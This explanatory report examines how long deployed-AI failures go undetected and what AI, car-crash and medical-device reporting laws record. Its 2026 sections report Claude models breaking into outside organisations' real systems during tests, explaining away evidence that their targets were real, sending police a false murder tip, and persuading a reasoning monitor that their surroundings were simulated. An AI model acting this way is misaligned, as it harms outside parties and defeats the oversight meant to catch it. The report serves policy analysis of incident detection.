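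The first bug had been active for most of its duration before Anthropic opened an investigation. In an update early on 9 September (UTC), the company wrote that it had opened one "last week", which means no earlier than 31 August. If opening the investigation counts as detection, finding the bug took 26 to 30 days and fixing it took at most four. Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs. In OpenAI's case, customers were the first to notice the missing audit logs.

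The known extent of the problem grew after the fixes. On 9 September Anthropic described two bugs, and on 12 September it added that the second had affected another model. Its technical postmortem on 17 September covered three. An analyst relying on the first update would have had the right dates for two bugs but missed the third.

The first bug's effects grew from 29 August, so much of its harm probably came in the last week, when users were also most likely to complain. A bug that stays small can run for a long time because each user sees only an occasional bad answer, which could just as well be one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

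### The searches of 2026

In 2026, two AI companies searched old records for harm their models had done outside the company. The cases they found came from tests or internal use, not from products customers were using. They still count as deployed AI failures, like the Medicare access, and they give unusually precise evidence of how long a failure can go unread in a company's logs.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began to check whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests, and stopped all such tests the same day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the real systems of other organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations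 on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by publication had not noticed anything.

The search had missed some records. In August, while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more test runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan selected 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that the review had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

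Other reviews found less serious problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check of recent internal tests of unreleased models, which found several faults in the closed test environments. None had led to a compromise of outside systems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action, some of them on websites run by American government agencies. The company called their effects minimal.

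In one of these actions, on 18 July, a Claude model that was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip arrived, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police had not known until then that an AI model sent the tip, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Their system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

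| Failure | Setting | Onset | Found by Anthropic | Days until found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude quality bug | Customer product | 5 August 2025 | 31 August to 4 September 2025 | 26–30 |
| Earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | Cybersecurity test | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 85–114 |
| Fourth incident | Cybersecurity test | January 2026 | August 2026 | 182–242 |
| False police tip | Internal use | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 |

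### What the searches show about latency

Anthropic's July search took about a day, but the oldest records it found had been available for about three months. Anthropic had no reason to look until OpenAI published its disclosure. If OpenAI had published in October instead, Anthropic might well have found its own incidents three months later, with the same staff and logs. Detection times at different companies are therefore not independent, and an analyst should not treat several discoveries from one summer as separate evidence of how quickly companies find failures.

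It is unclear how far these delays apply to customer products. Anthropic had complete records of its tests and could read them at any time, which should have made detection easier than in a product. But a test has no customers who might complain, and the models in the cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards and monitoring used on the public versions. Anthropic later tried the safeguards from one public model on the three incidents it had disclosed in July and found that they would have blocked all three.

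The wider search is reassuring about serious incidents, but less so than its size, 481 million records, might suggest. It found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. However, a search that catches only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so this result cannot rule out that the search missed half of them. The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like, which may have made them easier to find than unknown incidents.

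Search results also depend on how serious a failure must be to get recorded. Anthropic announced the result of the wider search 19 days before it found the police tip. That announcement was still accurate, because it said only that no other case was as severe as the four, and the company considers the tip much less serious, though the police saw it differently. Analysts comparing companies should check that they used the same threshold, since a company that records minor cases will seem to have more failures and, if minor cases take longer to find, slower detection.

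Since July, Anthropic has added a monitor meant to detect attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, stop the test and alert a person. If it works, it should cut the detection time for such attempts from months to seconds. In trials on the past incidents, Anthropic found its new live monitors reliable. But another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed one incident because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Automatic monitoring can fail in the same cases as the model it watches, and those cases would stay hidden longest.

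### When the explanation changes

Anthropic's account of the cause changed within six weeks. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. On 9 September it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what the models believed. After re-running parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models had explained away signs that the targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

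This revision changes what would count as a complete fix. Closing the connection that someone left open is enough if that was the only cause. If the models are also reckless, closing it only contains the problem, which could return wherever a model has access to real systems.

Anthropic's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the problem remains. In a simulated version of one kind of test, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which gives a residual ratio of about 0.4 for users who move to them. Anthropic is cautious about these results because a model may behave differently in a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

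An early postmortem is a better source for dates than for causes. Anyone who sorts incidents by failure mode should wait for the later account, if there is one, and record both versions.

### Which failures companies publish

Published postmortems can make detection look slower or faster than it was, depending on which failures a company chooses to write about. Suppose a company has 100 failures in a year. Its monitors catch 80 within a day, before customers notice. Customer complaints reveal another 15 after 20 days, and the company finds the last five in old logs after 100 days. If it publishes postmortems only for failures that customers knew about first, the median detection time will be 20 days, though the true median is a day or less. If it publishes only the failures its monitors caught, the median will still be a day or less, but nobody outside the company will learn of the 20 slow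 cases.

Most well-known postmortems cover failures that customers had already complained about, including GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's posts about "white genocide" and Claude's faulty answers. They probably make the typical failure seem to take longer to find than it does. They also leave out failures that a company found late and did not disclose, or never found.

A company writing a postmortem also chooses which dates to emphasise. Anthropic could truthfully write in July that it had found all three incidents by the day after its review began, but an outsider could also count from April, when the earliest incident occurred. The company also stressed that it had made the discovery through its own review, and listed ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's. These choices are not dishonest, but they leave readers to work out the detection latency themselves, which is possible only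 because Anthropic also gave the month of the earliest incident.

People outside the company can sometimes supply dates. ABC News got the false tip's time of submission and date of discovery from the police, and documents tabled in Australia's parliament provided dates for the Medicare case. In its October report, Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot ask the organisations what they noticed and when.

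Postmortems usually have no denominator. Fifteen of them could represent 15 failures or 1,500, and they seldom state how much the faulty system was used. The retrospective searches have denominators, but they are easy to misuse. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July came from six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent) when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it.

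These figures differ by a factor of almost 5,000, mainly because they measure different things. AISI's 43 runs were of a single model, which it had deliberately given internet access, as it did in all such tests at the time. Anthropic's July search covered several models, and its 141,006 runs were those in which the company believed at the time that Claude could have got online, whether or not it did. An analyst would need the number of runs with a working connection to estimate how often models behave this way when they have the chance, and the total number of runs to estimate the overall risk from a testing programme.

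### The case for voluntary, blameless disclosure

In a blameless postmortem, a company looks for weaknesses in its systems and procedures instead of someone to punish. The idea is that engineers who do not fear for their jobs will give honest dates and admit what they missed. Anthropic cited this practice in July, writing that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although an outside partner had built the tests.

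The events of 2026 are good evidence for this kind of disclosure, whether or not the law required it. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to find incidents that neither it nor the two organisations it reached had noticed. Anthropic urged other developers to search their records too. Sharing files with METR then exposed the gap in Anthropic's first search. Without these steps, the four incidents might still be unnoticed in the logs, and an outside observer would not have counted them.

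Because Anthropic reported quickly, its first account was incomplete and partly wrong about the cause, but the company corrected it in public. A developer that expects punishment for every error in its first account has a reason to wait until it is certain, and the affected organisations stay uninformed while it waits. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its delay in telling Services Australia.

A company that discloses voluntarily can stop when disclosure becomes expensive. ABC News reported that the Hugging Face incident led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, and McGregor blames consequences of this kind for companies' reluctance to share their records. A blameless account can also leave out facts that an injured person needs, such as who knew of a risk and decided to accept it.

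Companies could address part of this problem by committing in advance to what they will publish. Anthropic has said it is setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If outsiders can read those criteria, they will know which kinds of failure should appear, but they would need access to the records to check that none are missing. Anthropic's agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. A reviewer with that access could check the onset dates and look for cases the company had left out.

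## What AI incident reporting laws record

Companies choose which failures to describe in a postmortem and which dates to give. Reporting laws limit that choice by requiring developers to report certain serious incidents to a public authority within a set number of days of learning about them. The European Union (EU) and several American states have passed such laws. The laws mainly set this deadline and require few of the dates an analyst needs.

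### Who must report, and when

The EU's AI Act contains two separate incident reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers (the Act's word for developers) of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets specific deadlines for Article 55 reports by companies that sign it. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier developers, which train models with the most computing power.

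| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | Now; Article 55 has applied since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From the start of 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
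| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Essentially as in California |
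| Clock starts | Provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | Signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement | Developer discovers the incident | Developer learns of the incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
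| Dates required | None named in the Article | Start and end of the incident | Date of the incident | Date of the incident |
| Published | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Annual summary | Annual summary |

California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets up incident reporting for any "frontier developer" and uses "large frontier developer" only for a separate duty to submit risk assessments. This supports the law firm ZwillGen's reading that the reporting duty applies to all frontier developers. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, limits the duty to large ones in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

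On a literal reading, the reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed rules for high-risk systems, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore give those as the start dates of the reporting duty. The National Law Review notes that the amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

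The Commission also had to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It issued a draft on 26 September 2025, and Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), property damage would have to exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price to count as serious under the draft. An organisation that uses the system (a deployer) would have 24 hours to tell the provider about an incident. An AI output could also trigger a report if it led to harm through a human decision, for example when a doctor relies on a faulty scan analysis.

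The draft makes a breach of fundamental rights reportable if it is serious and affects many people. The draft's examples include a recruitment tool that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. Incident databases tend to miss such harms, so Article 73 could eventually supply cases that press reports do not, but those cases will be spread over several archives. Where another EU law already requires equivalent reports, as in parts of finance and energy, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

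### The clock starts when the developer knows

All four clocks start with someone's knowledge. Article 73 also requires a provider to report immediately once it has established that its system probably caused the incident, even if the 15 days have not run out. The total delay has two parts:

*time from incident to report = time to detection + time from detection to report*

The deadlines limit only the second part. Suppose an AI agent leaves its developer's test environment on 1 March 2027 and shuts down a Belgian hospital's computers for a few hours. A patient dies, and the hospital blames criminals. The developer has signed the EU code and is subject to California's law. Under California's law, the case counts as a loss of control that caused a death. Under the code, it counts as both a death and a serious cybersecurity breach, and the breach has the shorter deadline.

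A developer that reviews its agents' logs every week finds the intrusion on 6 March, while one that reads them only after a complaint learns of it on 1 September, when the police trace the attack.

| | Developer that reviews logs weekly | Developer that waits for complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes aware | 6 March (day 5) | 1 September (day 184) |
| Deadline under the EU code | 11 March (day 10) | 6 September (day 189) |
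| Deadline in California | 21 March (day 20) | 16 September (day 199) |

Both developers can meet every deadline, so an authority that punished late reports would punish neither, although one took 37 times as long as the other to find the failure. New York's shorter limit of 72 hours would barely help, reducing the slower developer's total only from 199 days to 187.

Signatories to the EU code agree to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and by telling users and other companies how to report problems. In the hospital case, none of those sources would have mentioned the model before September. A signatory that hardly looked would breach the code, but an authority would find that much harder to prove than a missed deadline.

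Even so, an authority could work out roughly how long detection took. Suppose the slower developer's report reaches the EU on 6 September and gives 1 March as the start of the incident. If the developer kept to the five-day limit, it became aware of the incident between 1 and 6 September, so detection took 184 to 189 days. A California report filed on the last permitted day would give a wider range, 184 to 199 days. Both ranges assume that the developer met the deadline. The authority cannot check this without the date of awareness, which neither the code nor California's law requires developers to report.

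The start date may also be lost by then. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signs of a developing incident are often scattered or overwritten by the time a provider hears of it. The Commission therefore wants providers to keep records before anything goes wrong.

The real cases of 2026 show the same split between the time taken to find a failure and the time taken to report it. OpenAI took at most 54 days to find its model's access to the Medicare website, then another 29 to tell the Australian agency. If the code's five-day limit had applied to that notice, it would have been due by 17 August, but the 54 days before discovery would still have broken no deadline. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, which would have met a 15-day limit, although the tip was by then 81 days old. Hoefer (2026), in *The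 Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts at least three clocks in the Philadelphia case.

The reporting deadline may never start for harms that build slowly and show up only in statistics. For example, if the provider of a hiring tool does not compare rejection rates between groups, it can receive scattered complaints for years without becoming aware of a serious incident.

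### How the rules met the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was the first prominent test of these rules. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

California's statute is narrower than the California Senate press release from its sponsor suggested. The release gave "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents. Under the statute, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly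 met the law's threshold. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, use essentially the same definition, so they would probably not have covered these incidents either.

California's emergency services office must send its first annual report on these incidents to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report may list few incidents or none. A low count would be weak evidence of how often frontier models fail, because the year's best-known failures fell below the reporting threshold.

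In Europe, it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to one of the harms listed for Article 73, and the break-in arguably caused none of them. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that those guidelines are not binding. They also report that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

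No American federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. In early October 2026, however, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report such incidents at once and repair any damage promptly, according to Hoefer. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting to federal officials.

In mid-October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Their main category, as Hoefer describes it, is the control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. The category includes incidents that affect no one outside the developer, but excludes outsiders' attacks on the model. In May and August, one of Anthropic's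 models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website, which looks like a control incident but is far below California's threshold.

The practices also cover near misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. Under the practices, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The logs would record when a failure began, even if people found it late. But the practices are not legally binding.

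None of the four rules in the table requires a developer to tell the public or the people and organisations its system harmed. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Fields that would produce timing data

Most reform proposals would widen the range of incidents developers must report. GovAI recommends including near misses and failures during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers carry out their planned fixes.

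*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, all in a standard format. It cites American healthcare, where voluntary reporting left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare. A sequel, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), sets out what every mandatory report should contain.

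*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a proposal from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, criticises New York's focus on models that need a lot of computing power. It proposes judging risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. It also calls for reports from companies throughout the supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what happens in copies that other people run. A reporting deadline that runs from when the developer learns of an incident may never start for those copies.

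Reports from several sources would also help analysts estimate how many incidents no source reported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent.

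Wider coverage alone would not produce detection times. A report also needs fields like these:

| Field | What it would measure | Nearest requirement in the EU code or California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Onset of the failure mode, as a range if uncertain | Start of the time to detection | Start date of the incident (EU code); date of the incident (California) |
| Date the developer became aware, and how it found out | Time to detection, separately for monitoring, complaints and later searches | None |
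| Dates of containment and of the fix | Time to mitigation and time to fix | End date of the incident and a description of the response (EU code) |
| Use of the affected version between onset and containment | Failure rate and pre-fix harm | A description of the harm, but no amount of use (EU code) |
| New incidents during a year after the fix | Recurrence | None |

The EU code comes closest, since its signatories must update their reports at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. But under the European Commission text, an incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures, and no one has to verify that they worked. In the bank example, the error came back almost three months after the fix, when the final report would already have been due.

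As in the AI Incident Database, the start date is for a single incident, so the failure mode may be older. The number of reports may also understate the number of incidents, because signatories may combine several similar incidents in one report.

The most useful addition to a reporting form would be the date the developer became aware of the incident and how it found out. This would take one line, and any developer that tracks its own reporting deadline already has the date.

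### Objections to asking for more

A company that searches its logs may create a legal duty to report what it finds. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* warns that regulators often act on reports and may order measures within seven days. Hoefer shares McGregor's concern that people could use a candid account against the company in court. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice.

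This is a serious objection because the best timing evidence from 2026 came from searches that companies chose to make. If each discovery brings a fine, developers can save money by waiting for complaints instead of searching. Wei and Heim find that systems meant both to teach safety lessons and to punish are rare, because fear of fines discourages the people who know most from reporting. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect developers that report early and candidly. Limiting a safe harbour to failures that developers find themselves would also reward searching. It should not let them avoid compensating victims for harm they caused.

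Minor reports could also overwhelm the authorities. If a developer's monitor blocks 200 attempts by agents to leave their test environments each day, reporting each one as a near miss would produce 73,000 reports a year. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the EU's attempts to prevent reporting fatigue, including exemptions for companies that already report under other laws. Only serious incidents need individual reports. For near misses, monthly totals with a median detection time would provide enough timing data, and the EU code already accepts aggregate data on them.

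A fix can also conflict with an investigation. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in ways that alter the system and might obscure the cause. The draft guidance gives the example of replacing a component involved in the incident. A cautious provider might therefore leave a faulty system running while it prepares its report, which would lengthen the time to mitigation. The Article reduces this risk by allowing an incomplete first report, so a provider can send a short notice and then start on the fix.

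Confidentiality is the main obstacle for outside researchers. The AI Act protects trade secrets, security and ongoing investigations. According to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, California's portal lets developers and the public submit reports confidentially. One good reason for confidentiality is that technical details could help future attackers.

Detection dates and methods reveal much less than technical details, so an authority could publish the median and 90th percentile of detection times without naming anyone. With only three or four incidents a year, readers might guess which company each figure came from. The authority could wait until it had, say, 20 cases from several developers, but under California's current threshold that could take many years.

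## What reporting on automated cars and medical devices has measured

For years, American regulators have required reports of certain failures in automated cars and AI-based medical devices. These reports contain useful dates and injury counts, but very little about how often the products fail per mile or per patient.

### The crash reporting order for automated cars

In June 2021 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report certain crashes. It covers automated driving systems such as Waymo's, which do all the driving under at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, which a person must supervise. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the impact to the end of the crash.

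The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Report within 5 days | No report |
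| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The order's deadlines start when a company has "notice" of a reportable crash. A company has notice once it receives information about the crash from any source, including a customer, a newspaper or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A complaint can therefore start the deadline while it is still waiting in a support queue. The AI laws' deadlines start when a developer "becomes aware" of an incident or "discovers" it, which leaves more room to argue about the start date. Fines for violating the order can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

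The 2025 amendment was part of a federal plan to speed up the development of automated vehicles, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Before the amendment, companies had one day to send a first report of a severe crash and had to file monthly reports even when they had nothing new to report. The amendment also ended the requirement to report a crash involving a Level 2 system just because a vehicle was towed away. Companies no longer have to report a crash in which another driver bumps into a stopped robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage. A drop in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore result from the new rules rather than safer cars.

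NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, with data up to 15 May 2026, lists no later amendment, and the order runs until April 2028. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government was also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. A separate planned rule, listed by the White House budget office (OMB), would identify ways to predict and track the vehicles' safety.

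### What the crash data leave out

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so a crash rate can't be calculated from the reports alone. Abraham and colleagues could calculate one for California only because the state separately collects mileage from companies testing there.

The number of reports also depends on how much data each car sends to its manufacturer. Automated driving systems usually record and transmit a lot. Many Level 2 cars do not, and because most are privately owned, the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. Suppose two manufacturers' fleets have 200 reportable crashes each over the same distance. One manufacturer learns of 95 per cent of its crashes from the cars' data and reports 190, while the other learns of 20 per cent from its customers and reports 40. The first manufacturer's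 cars appear almost five times as dangerous only because it monitors them better.

A manufacturer that relies on customers to report crashes will also learn of them later, but it can still meet every deadline, as under the AI reporting laws.

Outsiders can't measure even the total delay precisely, because the public files give dates only by month and year. If a crash happened in March and NHTSA received the report in April, the delay could be anywhere from one to 60 days. Several companies may also report the same crash if they have different information. NHTSA gives these reports a shared identifier so users can match them, but this can fail if a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong.

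The order does not require companies to report failures that cause no collision, such as when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone. In July 2026 NHTSA's head told companies to quickly address a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A car can block an ambulance without touching it, so crash reports would miss many of these cases too.

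### Cruise's missing detail

A report can be submitted on time and still omit the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the part of the video up to the first stop, and that it received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision.

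California's utilities regulator later fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

A human driver caused the first collision, and the clearest sign of a fault in Cruise's software was what the car did afterwards. Cruise learned of that within hours, but the California department did not get the full video for 11 days. Everyone knew about the crash itself at once, so its detection latency was practically zero, and an analyst who had only the date of the first report would have recorded a prompt disclosure.

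### Clearance, adverse events and recalls

Most AI-based medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The procedure does not require prospective testing on people.

Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer must send the FDA an adverse-event report within 30 days of learning that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The deadline is five days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

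In a recall, a company corrects a device or removes it from use. Companies start almost all recalls themselves. The FDA has ordered only four since it gained the power to do so in 1990, according to CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans From Medical Device Industry*, which cites government auditors. The date of a recall is therefore usually when the company decided to act, which may be long after it learned of the fault.

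### How soon companies recall AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) had a total of 182 recalls, 43.4 per cent of them within a year of clearance. That is about twice the share reported for all devices cleared through 510(k).

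The 43.4 per cent is a share of recalls rather than of devices, and some devices had several recalls. It is also subject to right truncation, because a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have been recalled in its third year. Part of the difference from other devices could be because AI devices are newer.

Lee and colleagues also calculated how long devices went without a recall, using a survival method that accounts for short follow-up. They reported the share of devices first recalled in each period.

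| Time since clearance | Devices with a first recall | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 1.7% | 0.9% |

Even after this correction, first recalls are still concentrated in the first year, which gives some support to the claim that failures surface early. But this applies only to failures that led to a recall, and a device with an unnoticed fault counts as a success in this table.

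The evidence on repairs is less encouraging. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls (59.3 per cent) were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Some companies may have corrected their devices long before the FDA closed the recalls. The study also excluded software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it could miss both quick repairs and the faults they fixed.

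*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study of 903 devices, found that those with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. It also linked missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. One possible explanation is that testing before release caught faults that patients would otherwise have encountered. Another is that careful companies both test more and make better devices.

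Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be one reason. Another possible reason is that large companies may sell more devices, so more people can notice a fault. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they had no data on how much hospitals used each device.

### Late reports and missing dates

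The adverse-event system records the date the manufacturer learned of an event, which the main AI reporting laws do not require. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) compared this date with the date the FDA received the report, using 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022 on all kinds of medical device.

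| Time from the manufacturer's notice to the FDA | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The BMJ Group press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, including those without a usable date. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, or 16 per cent of those with valid dates, and 1,004 of these late reports were of deaths. Two-thirds of the late reports were more than six months old when they arrived.

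Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so an industry-wide average would not describe a typical company well. Manufacturers also supply the dates themselves and could misreport them.

These delays are measured from when the manufacturer hears of an event, so estimating how long the manufacturer took to hear of it also requires the date of the event. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. The event date was missing from 32 per cent of these reports, compared with 21.9 per cent for devices in general, and the event location was missing from all of them.

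### Why the forms fit AI errors poorly

Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Their manufacturers may have been unusually diligent about reporting, and the reports don't include how much each product was used, so these two products were not necessarily the worst. Many reports on the glucose monitor described mistakes by users, such as testing with expired strips.

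The forms class each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, but the classification may have nothing to do with the AI. According to the narratives in both reports classed as deaths, the device was not involved. In another case, a manufacturer reported an injury after a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, but later found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake.

One patient's result often cannot show whether an AI device is faulty. Babic and colleagues describe a device that estimates a patient has an 80 per cent chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, because its estimate implied a 20 per cent chance of that outcome. But if it makes the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. No doctor would see this in a single case, and the rules do not require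 anyone to report it.

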